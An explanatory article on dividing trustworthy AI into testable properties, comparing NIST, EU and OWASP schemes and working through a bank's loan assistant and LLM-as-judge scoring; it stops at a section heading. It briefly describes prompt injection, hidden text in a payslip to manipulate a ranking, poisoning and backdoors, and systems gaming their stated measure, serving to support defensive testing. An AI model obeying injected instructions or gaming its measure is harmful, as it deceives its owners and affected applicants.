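# Dividing trustworthy AI into testable properties, and what cannot be tested directly

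## What trustworthy AI means and what counts as a test

Trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that people have good reason to rely on for a stated use. The term covers qualities such as accuracy, security, privacy and fairness, and no single measurement captures them all. Governments, standards bodies and companies therefore divide trustworthiness into separate properties, gather evidence about each, and use that evidence when deciding whether to deploy a system. Tests supply only part of the evidence, because some of the properties cannot be tested directly.

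### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, and trustworthiness is whether that thing deserves the reliance. People may trust a chatbot just because it writes fluently, or distrust a diagnostic tool that makes fewer mistakes than their doctor. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ties trustworthiness to a system's intended use. For example, a translation tool may deserve reliance for restaurant menus but not for hospital consent forms. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) presents "justified trust" as the aim of AI assurance. To achieve it, organisations measure and evaluate how trustworthy a system is, then communicate their findings to the people who must decide whether to rely on it.

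Researchers studying trustworthiness often measure trust instead. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from 2018 to 2025 at two AI ethics conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). Of the 241 papers containing the word "trustworthiness", they analysed the 43 that engaged closely enough with the concept. They report a "problematic conflation" of measuring trust and measuring trustworthiness. Some researchers asked participants to rate a system on a questionnaire, or counted how often participants' answers agreed with the system's. Others calculated error measures from the system's output. Ratings and agreement counts describe the participants, so if people follow a system's wrong answers as readily as its right ones, agreement can be high no matter how bad the system is.

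Mehrotra and colleagues note that a company selling an AI product has little reason to tell customers they trust it too much, since doing so would reduce sales. High user confidence is therefore weak evidence that a system is trustworthy. The review covers two ethics conferences and leaves out engineering practice, so it cannot show how often professional AI testers mistake users' trust for trustworthiness.

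### Where the lists of properties came from

Two public bodies drew up the lists that later schemes most often start from. In June 2018, the European Commission set up an independent expert group and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). A first draft of the guidelines drew more than 500 comments. The final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), set out seven requirements. In July 2020, the group turned these into a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess their own systems.

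The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, followed in January 2023. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary, and the agency wrote it after several rounds of public comment and a series of workshops. It is now revising the text. One chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The two lists match only in part:

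| NIST characteristic | Nearest European Commission requirement |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety |
| Safe | Technical robustness and safety |
| Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety |
| Accountable and transparent | Accountability; transparency |
| Explainable and interpretable | Transparency |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
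| No separate characteristic | Human agency and oversight |
| No separate characteristic | Societal and environmental well-being |

One of the European group's requirements covers three of the American agency's characteristics, and the group lists human oversight and the environment as separate requirements. Both lists came out of consultation, so they record what the participants agreed was important, whether or not anyone knows how to measure it.

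NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and as the base for the other characteristics on its list. Reliability here means performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. A system that keeps data private and resists attack is still no use if its answers are wrong. NIST sets accountability and transparency apart because they relate to all the other characteristics. It acknowledges that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but argues that outsiders will struggle to find out whether an opaque system has any of these faults, and will struggle more as the system changes.

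Transparency comes up in 21 of the 43 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, but security comes up in only four, and reliability and safety in only three each.

Later papers divide trustworthy AI differently. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) list six requirements and treat safety, data governance and environmental well-being as underpinning them. Pu and colleagues arrive at eight groups. In *The Journey to Trustworthy AI*, Nasr-Azadani and Chatelain (2024) compared the principles of four international and national bodies and concluded that trustworthy AI has no concrete definition, only sets of desired attributes that vary with each body's mission. They think a universal framework is infeasible. A tester therefore has to choose a division, which can be as coarse as the three domains (security, privacy and responsible AI) in the AI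 Testing Guide from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security.

### Kinds of evidence

Suppose a bank wants to use a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to read loan applications, recommend decisions and answer applicants' questions. The bank can learn about this system in several ways, and each supports different conclusions.

A test is a repeatable procedure in which a tester gives the system inputs, observes what it does and compares the result with a criterion fixed beforehand. The bank might run 1,000 old applications through the model and require it to predict repayment correctly in at least 95% of them. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* describes performance testing similarly, as assessment against "predetermined quantitative requirements or benchmarks". A failure in a sound test shows that a fault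 exists, but a pass shows only that the system met the criterion on those inputs, in that configuration and at that time. To extend the result to other applicants, the bank must also argue that the old applications resemble the new ones.

In an inspection, someone examines a system's parts and documents without running it. The inspector might read the code, look through the training data or check who holds the passwords. This can establish that the bank stripped account numbers from the training data, or that there is a filter between the model and the customer. A test is needed to find out whether the filter catches anything.

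Auditors mostly look at the organisation. UK government guidance describes a compliance audit as a review of adherence to internal policies, outside regulation and, where relevant, the law. Such an audit could establish that a named manager approved every new version of the loan model, as the bank's rules require, but not that the rules were any good. However, the same guidance describes a "bias audit" as an assessment of an algorithm's inputs and outputs for unfair bias, and much of that work is testing. A buyer who hears that a system has passed an audit should therefore ask which kind it was.

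Monitoring means watching the system in service. It is the only one of these methods that involves real applicants with real stakes, and NIST notes that organisations often assess the validity and reliability of deployed systems this way. Its weakness is that staff learn of a wrongful refusal only after the applicant has received it, and only if the bank logs the information that would reveal it.

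Finally, a proof is a mathematical demonstration that a system satisfies a stated requirement, a practice engineers call formal verification. A proof can cover every input within its assumptions, even when there are too many to test. For a small scoring formula, the bank could prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score if everything else is equal. But the requirement must be expressible in mathematics, which excludes requirements such as "the applicant understood the explanation." Proofs can also be relevant to the other methods. NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating.

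### Verification and validation

Engineers use evidence of all these kinds for two purposes. To verify a system is to confirm that it meets its specification. To validate it is to confirm that it is fit for its intended use, and Mehrotra and colleagues, following an international quality standard, add that the confirmation has to come from real conditions of use. (Construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the property it is supposed to measure, is a separate idea with a confusingly similar name.)

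The loan model shows how a system can meet its specification and still do the wrong job. Suppose the specification requires the model to agree with the bank's former loan officers in 95% of cases, and the bank verifies that it does. If those officers habitually turned down good applicants from certain districts, the model will turn them down too, even though the bank wanted to know who would repay.

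AI systems often lack a detailed specification. Programmers of a conventional system write down what each part should do, whereas developers of a learned model choose data and a training objective, and most of the detailed behaviour emerges from training without anyone specifying it. Developers therefore have less to verify against and have to rely more on validation, which is slower and more expensive. This may help explain why 34 of the 43 papers in the review by Mehrotra and colleagues did not explicitly verify or validate anything. Five of the remaining nine relied on surveys of people. The vocabulary is also still settling. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard of terms for checking products against requirements, included "verification" and "validation" only from its second edition.

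### Why AI systems are hard to test

Testers of AI systems often have neither repeatable outputs nor a reference for checking whether an output is right. With a payroll program, they have both, because the program returns the same tax figure each time a clerk enters the same salary, and testers can check that figure against the tax tables.

Language models usually pick each next word at random from among the likely ones, so the same question can get a correct answer on one run and a false one on the next. A single run therefore shows only one of the model's possible answers. If the loan model gives an applicant unlawful advice in 1% of runs of a certain question, a tester who asks it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Developers can switch off much of the randomness, but the test results then describe the product only if the bank also switches it off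 for customers. Some AI systems, such as trained scoring models, normally return the same result every time they receive the same inputs.

The range of inputs causes more trouble. Programmers of conventional software write the rules that separate one case from another, and a tester who can read those rules can try an example or two from each case. A language model contains no such written rules, and it accepts free text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible sequences of 20 words. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to try, so testers have to work from samples. A small change of wording can also change the answer. NIST asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, which is sensible for measuring accuracy. It also asks that systems behave acceptably in uses that nobody anticipated, but nobody can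 draw a representative sample of those uses. Attackers also search for the inputs that the tester left out.

A test also needs a way to determine whether an output is correct, which software testers call an "oracle". For payroll software, the tax tables serve as the oracle, but much of what the loan model produces has no equivalent. Two experienced loan officers may disagree about whether an explanation to an applicant was clear, or whether a refusal was fair. Even where a fact would settle the question, the bank may never learn it. For example, it does not find out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. Kowald and colleagues observe that evaluators can use established metrics for technical requirements such as robustness, while human-centred requirements often call for ethical, legal and cultural judgement. The problem is worse for trustworthiness as a whole. Mehrotra and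 colleagues find no ground truth for how much trustworthiness a given performance or explainability score represents.

### The decision to sign off

Someone still has to approve or reject the loan model, and regulators expect several kinds of evidence to support that decision. The OCC (2026), the US supervisor of national banks, has issued its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of advanced AI (which it calls "Super Intelligence"), including in credit decisions. The framework has separate headings for testing, performance monitoring, internal audit and accountability. The UK government also advises organisations to combine techniques and warns that there will never be a "silver bullet". Both approaches still require judgement. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to people, and cautions that addressing its trustworthiness characteristics one at a time will not ensure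 that a system is trustworthy.

The officer who signs is vouching for a whole system in a particular use. The officer receives separate results: 96% correct on old applications, two leaks of personal data in 500 attempts, and an audit report with four findings. No test can return "trustworthy" as a result, so the officer has to decide whether these results justify signing, given whatever is missing.

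## Choosing how to divide trustworthiness

How a bank divides trustworthiness largely determines what the officer who signs off on an AI system learns about it. If the bank divides it into security, privacy and fairness, the officer receives results on those properties and may never learn that the system misquotes interest rates.

Suppose the bank narrows its plan to a loan assistant that answers applicants' questions in a chat window and ranks their applications for review by loan officers, who make every decision. A language model rented from a vendor writes the answers using a store of documents about the bank's loans. It also extracts figures from applicants' payslips for a second model, which the bank trained on past loans to rank the applications. The ranking matters even though people decide, because an applicant near the bottom of the queue may wait weeks for an answer.

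### The OWASP AI Testing Guide

OWASP (2025) released version 1 of its AI Testing Guide on 26 November 2025 and describes it as the first open, community-driven standard for testing the trustworthiness of AI systems. Marco Morana and Matteo Meucci wrote a first draft between April and June that year. The guide's premise is that "Security is not sufficient, AI Trustworthiness is the real objective".

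OWASP supports the premise with a list of nine ways AI systems fail. Attackers cause some of these failures, for instance by planting bad examples in the training data. At least five can happen without an attacker: biased results, invented facts, behaviour that departs from what the user or organisation wanted, outputs that nobody can explain, and performance that worsens over time. A security tester who failed to break into the loan assistant would learn very little about whether it treats applicants fairly.

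OWASP's release announcement does not name the guide's three domains. Kumar, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide 2025*, an article for a company that sells security training, describes trustworthy AI as the combined strength of the three:

- Security is resilience against attacks that manipulate or corrupt the system.
- Privacy is the protection of training data from leaks and from attacks that infer what the data contained.
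- Responsible AI covers fairness and transparency, and the prevention of bias and toxic content.

Kumar's wording for privacy is narrower than the guide's tests, which also cover leaks of what users type. Such leaks are probably the larger risk for the loan assistant, since applicants will type their incomes and debts into the chat.

OWASP also divides the system itself into four layers, which according to Kumar follow Google's Secure AI Framework. The application layer is everything around the model that users and other software use directly. Tests of this layer include prompt injection, in which a user types instructions meant to override the developer's, and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides the instructions in a document that the system will read. The model layer is the trained model. A tester might check it for membership inference (working out whether a particular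 person's record was in the training data) or inversion (reconstructing such records from the model's outputs). The infrastructure layer is the computers, software components and pipelines that build and run the model. The data layer is the information used to train the model or supplied to it while it is in use.

Domains group the properties that a tester wants to check, and layers show where to aim the test. Suppose one applicant sees another's income in the chat window. The application may have mixed up two conversations, the language model may have memorised the figure in training, or someone may have left the document store open. All three are privacy failures, but different engineers would repair them, and a test aimed at one layer could miss the other two.

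Testers choose their tests by working out how the system could go wrong. In a conference talk, Meucci and Morana (2026) describe splitting a system into the four layers, identifying threats to each, and turning the threats into testable hypotheses. For the bank, one hypothesis might be that an applicant can move up the queue by hiding text in a payslip. Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*, an unsigned blog post, gives four steps for every test, which do not include setting a pass mark: define the objective, execute the test, interpret the response and recommend a remedy.

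### Sorting the tests by domain

OWASP's public repository has one file for each of its 32 tests: 14 for the application layer, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. Some summaries give a higher number. For example, mastepanoski's *owasp-ai-testing*, a set of instructions for running the tests with an AI agent, gives a total of 44, although its own numbering also adds up to 32.

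OWASP groups the tests by layer, so sorting them by domain takes some judgement. The table below sorts each test by the harm it is meant to reveal. This is based on mastepanoski's short descriptions of the tests' aims and, for most of the infrastructure and data tests, on their names alone. Responsible AI here covers fairness, harmful output, transparency and explanation.

| Domain | Application | Model | Infrastructure | Data |
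|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; unsafe outputs; agentic behaviour limits; prompt disclosure; embedding manipulation; model extraction | Evasion attacks; runtime model poisoning | Supply chain tampering; resource exhaustion; plugin boundary violations; capability misuse; fine-tuning poisoning; model theft during development | None |
| Privacy | Input leakage | Membership inference; inversion attacks | None | Training data exposure; data minimisation and consent |
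| Responsible AI | Content bias; toxic output; explainability and interpretability | None | None | Dataset diversity and coverage; harmful content in data |
| Security and privacy | Sensitive data leak | None | None | Runtime exfiltration |
| Security and responsible AI | None | Poisoned training sets | None | None |
| None of the three | Hallucinations; over-reliance on AI | Robustness to new data; goal alignment | None | None |

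Poisoning means corrupting what a model learns from, and exfiltration means smuggling data out. An evasion attack is a small change to an input that makes the model misread it. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and a system like the loan assistant uses them to find relevant documents. "Unsafe outputs" belongs under security, even though the name suggests a test for offensive language, because mastepanoski describes its aim as finding outputs that would attack other software, such as a database command hidden in an answer.

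Fifteen of the 32 tests concern only security, and three more concern it in part. Five concern only privacy, and another five only responsible AI. Security's share is large for a guide whose premise is that security is not enough. This may be because Meucci and Morana both come from application security, or because security testers have catalogued more kinds of attack than ethicists have kinds of unfairness. The number of tests is only a rough measure of emphasis, though, because a thorough bias test can take far longer than a check for a tampered file.

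Three tests each fit two domains. The test for sensitive data leaks looks for personal details and also for passwords, which matter mainly to security. The test for runtime exfiltration is similar, since the stolen data could belong to a customer or to the bank. A tester looking for poisoned training sets may find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave) or a bias that someone introduced.

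Four tests fit none of the three domains. The test for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, measures whether its answers are right. The test for robustness to new data measures whether performance holds up when the inputs change. The goal alignment test checks whether a system scores well on its stated measure without achieving what its owners wanted. The over-reliance test, which is mostly about people, examines whether the product's design encourages users to trust it without checking. The bank could widen responsible AI to include all four, but the domain would then be little more than a catch-all category.

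The line between security and privacy is no clearer. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, from a sister project, defines security as preventing unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. Under that definition, every leak of personal data is a security failure, and four of the five privacy tests would move to security. Only the test for data minimisation and consent would remain under privacy, because a bank can collect too much about its customers without anyone gaining unauthorised access.

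The borders between layers are also uncertain. OWASP lists hallucinations and model extraction (copying a model by querying it repeatedly) under the application, but Srivastava's article for a security testing firm, *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, discusses both under the model. OWASP lists poisoned training sets under the model and fine-tuning poisoning under infrastructure, although both are faults in the data. If the bank gave its data team only the five "data" tests, the team would run neither poisoning test.

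### Where reliability and governance belong

Accounts of the guide differ on whether it includes reliability. Kumar's three domains omit it, but Srivastava lists six properties: security, privacy, reliability, fairness, transparency and safety. Fairness, transparency and safety largely fit within Kumar's responsible AI domain, so reliability is the main difference between the two. The sales listing for the print edition of *OWASP AI Testing Guide* (Morana and Meucci, 2025) gives security, safety, privacy and reliability, and Hacker Noob Tips also includes reliability. The repository supports including it, since the tests for hallucinations and for robustness to new data both bear on whether a system performs as required.

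Still, one reason to keep reliability apart from the domains is that results in all of them depend on it. Suppose the loan assistant produces a different ranking each time an officer reloads the page. A tester who compares districts in one ranking and finds no bias has learned little about the next ranking. In this sense, reliability is an enabling condition, which must hold for test results to mean much or be acted on but is not itself a test target in a given scheme. The part about not being a test target fits Kumar's version of the guide better than it fits the test list.

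Governance fits the definition better. It means the roles, rules, records and powers an organisation uses to make decisions about its AI systems and answer for them. None of the 32 tests covers it. In *AI Inside*, Meucci (2025) assigns threats that arise in development to the Testing Guide and governance risks to a separate OWASP project, the AI Maturity Assessment. In that assessment, an organisation answers questions about its practices in eight areas, including governance, data management and operations, and scores them from 0 for no maturity to 1 for full maturity. Srivastava leaves governance to NIST's framework and to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation.

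None of these writers calls governance or reliability an enabling condition, but there is a practical reason to treat governance as one. If a tester finds a data leak before a launch that nobody has the power to postpone, the finding protects no one. *Trustworthy and Responsible AI* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, comes close to this view by placing its testable dimensions "within an overarching AI governance framework".

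### Criteria for a good division

Four criteria help in choosing between schemes.

The first is coverage, which means that every serious way the system could fail someone should have a place in the scheme. It is best to list the failures before looking at any scheme, since people who start from the headings tend to think only of failures that match them.

The parts should also have little overlap. If two parts cover the same fault, the bank may count it twice in its report. Worse, the security team and the privacy team may each assume the other is handling it.

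Next, each part should be specific enough to test. "Responsible AI" is too broad, but a tester can compare the rankings of two applicants with the same income and debts who live in different districts.

Finally, each part needs one person to arrange the tests and answer for the result. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* lists roles that could supply this person: test engineers, who design and run test cases; legal and ethics advisers, who make sure that testing addresses their requirements; operational teams, who monitor the system in service; and senior responsible owners, who decide whether to proceed. With so many people involved, work can easily be missed unless the bank records who is responsible for each part.

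These criteria conflict, most often coverage with testability. If the bank adds "benefit to society" to its scheme, the scheme covers more of what people mean by trustworthy AI, but it also includes a property that no one can fully test. A narrow scheme avoids that problem by leaving out important properties.

NIST's seven characteristics have good coverage, including safety, reliability and accountability, which are not headings in the three domains. But they overlap by design, since accountability and transparency relate to all the others. They also include no tests for the bank to use, and "accountable" describes an organisation at least as much as it describes software. The list is therefore more useful for checking a plan for large gaps than as the plan itself.

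The OWASP guide is far easier to act on because each of its domains leads to named tests. Each of the nine failures that OWASP lists has at least one matching test. The guide covers the European Commission's requirements less completely, and none of its tests concerns the environment. Many tests also have two plausible owners, an engineer based on the test's layer and a specialist, such as a data protection officer, based on its domain, so the bank has to choose one.

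OWASP has a second scheme, the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which is much more testable. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, on subjects such as input validation, access control, supply chains and monitoring, and OWASP intends every requirement to be verifiable. One of them reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An inspector can check this from the configuration and logs, whereas many of the Testing Guide's tests require someone to attack or question the running system.

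Each AISVS requirement also has one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for all AI systems, level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 is for settings that need defence against sophisticated attacks. Numbered requirements are easy to assign to named people or copy into a contract. But the standard covers only security, and OWASP states that it is "not a governance framework", so the loan assistant could meet all 191 requirements and still rank applicants unfairly.

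Bitkom announces three dimensions in its guideline but names four: security, safety, fairness and explainability. Separating security from safety is useful because it distinguishes malicious interference from harm that the system causes in ordinary operation. The bank could then classify a misquoted interest rate under safety, whereas the error does not clearly fit any of OWASP's three domains. Privacy is not one of the four, so a lender that holds thousands of payslips would need to add it. Bitkom also calls the dimensions interdependent and wants organisations to address them jointly, so it accepts that they may overlap.

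No scheme does best on all four criteria. For the loan assistant, the three OWASP domains are a reasonable starting point because they come with tests, provided the bank adds categories for the failures they leave out.

### Dividing the loan assistant

The bank begins by writing down who relies on the assistant and for what. Applicants rely on its answers when deciding how much to borrow, and loan officers rely on its ranking when deciding whose application to read first. Nobody relies on it for the final decision, so the bank does not need to show that the assistant could make one. If officers later begin to approve whatever is at the top of the list, they will be relying on it for the final decision, and the bank will have to revise how it divides trustworthiness.

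Next, the bank's engineers sketch the system in four layers. The application layer includes the chat window, the software that reads payslips and the instructions to the language model. The model layer contains two models, which need separate tests because they fail in different ways. The infrastructure layer consists of the servers and the vendor's connection. The data layer consists of past loans, product documents and applicants' files.

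The bank then asks loan officers, lawyers, security staff and some former applicants how the assistant could let someone down. It places each answer in a domain or under one of the two enabling conditions, and names an owner. A shortened version of the result might look like this:

| Possible failure | Domain or condition | Main layer | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a payslip moves an application up the queue | Security | Application | Head of security |
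| The chat reveals another applicant's income | Privacy | Application | Data protection officer |
| The bank keeps payslips from people who withdrew | Privacy | Data | Data protection officer |
| Applicants from some districts rank lower than others with the same finances | Responsible AI | Model | Fair lending manager |
| An applicant who asks about a delay receives an invented reason | Responsible AI | Application | Fair lending manager |
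| Officers approve the top of the list without reading the files | Responsible AI | Application | Head of lending |
| An answer misquotes an interest rate | Reliability | Application | Loan product manager |
| The ranking gets worse after a recession | Reliability | Model | Head of data science |
| The vendor replaces the language model and nobody at the bank reviews the change | Governance | None | Senior responsible owner |

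The bank could have classified several of these faults differently. The invented reason for a delay is a false statement, just like the misquoted rate, so both could have gone under reliability. The bank put the invented reason under responsible AI because an applicant who hears the wrong reason cannot correct a mistake in their file. The loan product manager still needs to see the result, since the same weakness in the language model may be causing both faults. The leaked income could have come from any of several layers, so the data protection officer owns the finding, and whichever team runs the faulty part repairs it.

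Over-reliance is the most awkward entry. The bank widens its definition of responsible AI slightly to include it and assigns it to the head of lending, who supervises the officers. Testers can check whether the screen warns officers that the ranking may be wrong, but the bank will have to watch officers at work to find out whether they take any notice.

With the table complete, the bank goes through OWASP's 32 tests to see which apply. Srivastava recommends choosing tests by architecture, data, capabilities and business risk rather than running every test on every system. The loan assistant cannot send money or change accounts, so the limits on agentic behaviour need less attention than they would for a system that issues refunds. If neither model learns from users' feedback while in service, testing for runtime model poisoning can wait until one does. OWASP's list also includes goal alignment,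 which is missing from the bank's list. The bank should add it in case the ranking has learned to copy the former loan officers' habits.

Other tests apply, but the bank cannot run them itself. It can search its own past loans for poisoned examples because it holds the data behind the ranking, but it has no access to the data behind the rented language model and must ask the vendor for evidence. The bank can use AISVS for this, since OWASP recommends citing its requirements when evaluating suppliers. The bank would need at least level 2 because personal data is involved, and OWASP names regulated industries among the users of level 3. The head of security can put the chosen requirements into the contract, but has to record the vendor's answers separately from the bank's own test results, because the bank has not confirmed them by observing the system.

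## Turning a property into a test with a pass mark

The bank's table of possible failures includes an answer that misquotes an interest rate. The loan product manager is responsible for that entry and has to turn it into something a tester can observe and count. This takes eight steps: name the property, make a specific claim about the system in a stated use, describe the behaviour that would disprove the claim, choose a measure, draw a sample of cases, set a threshold, reach a verdict and decide on a remedy.

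### Property and claim

The property "the assistant is reliable" is too vague to test because it leaves open which task the assistant performs and for whom. The manager narrows it to the claim that the assistant does not state false repayment terms when an applicant asks in the chat window about a loan the bank currently offers.

An assistant could satisfy this claim by telling every applicant to phone the bank. The manager therefore adds a second claim, that the assistant answers any question the bank's documents cover. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, when they ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule). Models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to score worse on benchmarks for excessive caution. If the bank tests both claims together, it will notice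 if engineers improve one result by making the other worse.

### Behaviour and measure

The behaviour to look for is text in the chat window that contradicts the bank's loan documents in force on the day of the conversation. The manager lists the terms that count: the interest rate, the monthly payment, the number of payments, the total repayable, and any fees or charges for paying early or late.

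Testers need to decide how to score borderline cases before the test starts. For example, the bank might accept a monthly payment rounded to the nearest dollar, but reject "rates from 6.9%" if the applicant has already given details that mean a rate of 9.9%, because the applicant would budget for payments that are too low. If testers decide after reading the answers, they can easily favour the assistant.

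The measure is the share of conversations that contain at least one false term. If testers counted individual statements instead, a talkative assistant would score better, because every extra correct statement would lower its error rate. Luo and Gao (2026), who work at Meta on agents that answer customers for businesses, also score whole conversations in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*. They point out that some failures, such as contradicting an earlier commitment, can't be seen in any single reply.

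### Construct validity

The manager wants to know whether applicants can rely on what the assistant tells them about repayment, but the measure counts only contradictions with the bank's documents. Construct validity concerns whether that count is a good enough stand-in for reliability.

The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure qualities, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach applied it to fairness in computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019, published at FAccT in 2021). They argue that many of the harms studied in that field arise because what people measure doesn't match the quality they care about.

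One of their examples is software that US healthcare providers use to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used the expected cost of care as a proxy. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with the same needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Better cost predictions would not have solved the problem, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

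Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity. Four of them are especially useful for the loan test:

- **Content validity** is whether the measure covers everything it should. A test that asks only about interest rates misses fees.
- **Convergent validity** is agreement with other sound measures of the same thing. The bank could compare its results with an experienced loan officer's review of the same conversations.
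- **Discriminant validity** is whether the measure avoids picking up something else. If the scoring software rejects "seven percent" because it expects "7%", the score partly measures formatting.
- **Predictive validity** is whether the results predict related facts outside the test, such as how many customers later complain about misquoted terms.

Validity is a matter of degree, so the bank has to gather evidence for it and cannot simply tick a box.

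Published benchmarks often lack evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. The ratings required judgement, and reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

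Desai and colleagues tested validity by checking whether benchmarks for the same quality rank models in the same order. Benchmarks for safety qualities often did not. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported measure of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. Scoring format was a stronger predictor of which benchmarks agreed than the quality they were supposed to measure. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement may mean that a quality has several sides, not that the benchmarks are bad. Even so, a benchmark's label is weak evidence of what it measures, and the bank would learn little about a model's accuracy on repayment terms from a high score on a general test of "factual accuracy".

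### Judging the answers

A person or a program has to decide whether each conversation contains a false term. The easiest method is to compare the assistant's answers with fixed ones, and 81% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used exact matching for at least some questions. This works when the answer is just a number, but not for a chat. Software that looks for "6.9%" will reject "just under seven percent" and accept "6.9%, fixed for the whole loan" even if the rate is variable. Formatting can also distort the results badly. When Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those of an earlier study, the average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four that used exact matching on free-text answers.

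Human raters understand paraphrases, but they get tired, overlook errors and disagree. They do better with the right documents. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, two raters without specialist legal training were given the official answers and the relevant law, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But high agreement does not prove that raters are right. Luo and Gao warn that raters can agree because they nearly always give the same verdict, and that their agreement may even fall as they start to notice more cases. Luo and Gao therefore check human labels against a separately audited set.

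Many testers now use a second language model as the judge. How well this works varies from task to task:

- In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of an assistant that answers students' questions about policy, GPT-5.4 was too generous. It gave answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while human raters gave 1.24. Kappa was only 0.14.
- The judge in *Beyond Case Law* was too strict. It accepted about 3% of the answers that humans marked wrong, but rejected 15% of those they marked right.
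- For *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a human reviewer checked 50 of a model judge's decisions about answers on the EU AI Act and agreed with all of them. The judge had given inconsistent verdicts on two of these cases, so a different draw could have produced 48 agreements.
- *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, includes a judge that missed violations up to 20 times as often as it wrongly flagged acceptable answers.

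With such a wide spread, the bank has to measure its own judge on its own conversations.

The judge also needs the right evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe an assistant that told a user it could not determine the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A language model judging only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also received the passages the assistant had retrieved, it identified a price range in one of them. On a larger set of claims, access to the source raised the accuracy of three judges from 57–59% to 78–80%, where guessing would score 50%. For the loan assistant, this means giving the judge the current loan documents along with the conversation.

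Adding more judges may not help, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the combined verdict of three language models did not beat the most accurate single judge in the main comparison, although that judge was picked after the results were known.

If testers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct the overall result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening:

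true share correct = (share judged correct + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Testers estimate both from a set of answers that humans have also labelled. Suppose the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 70%. If 60% of the answers are correct, the judge will mark 66% as correct, and if 99% are correct, it will mark only 89% as correct.

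The correction becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the denominator for one judge on biology questions and got 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same correction for two models can make the worse one look better. The bank therefore cannot assume that a judge it has checked on one language model will be as accurate on the next.

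The formula is not much use when failures are as rare as the bank hopes false terms will be. A judge with 90% sensitivity would wrongly reject about 30 of 300 correct conversations, and one or two real errors would be hard to pick out among them. It is better for loan officers to read all 300 conversations before launch. A model judge can screen larger numbers later, as long as people check everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes.

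### Choosing the cases

The sample should resemble the questions that applicants will ask. Before launch there are no chat logs, so the bank can draw at random from the emails and phone calls its staff have answered. Questions chosen for convenience can mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict its performance on larger numbers.

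The bank should also write some difficult questions, such as one about a loan whose rate changed yesterday. These help find faults, but testers should report the results separately, because the failure rate on hard questions does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. Developers should not see either set in advance, or they may fix those particular answers without fixing the underlying weakness.

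### What a clean run proves

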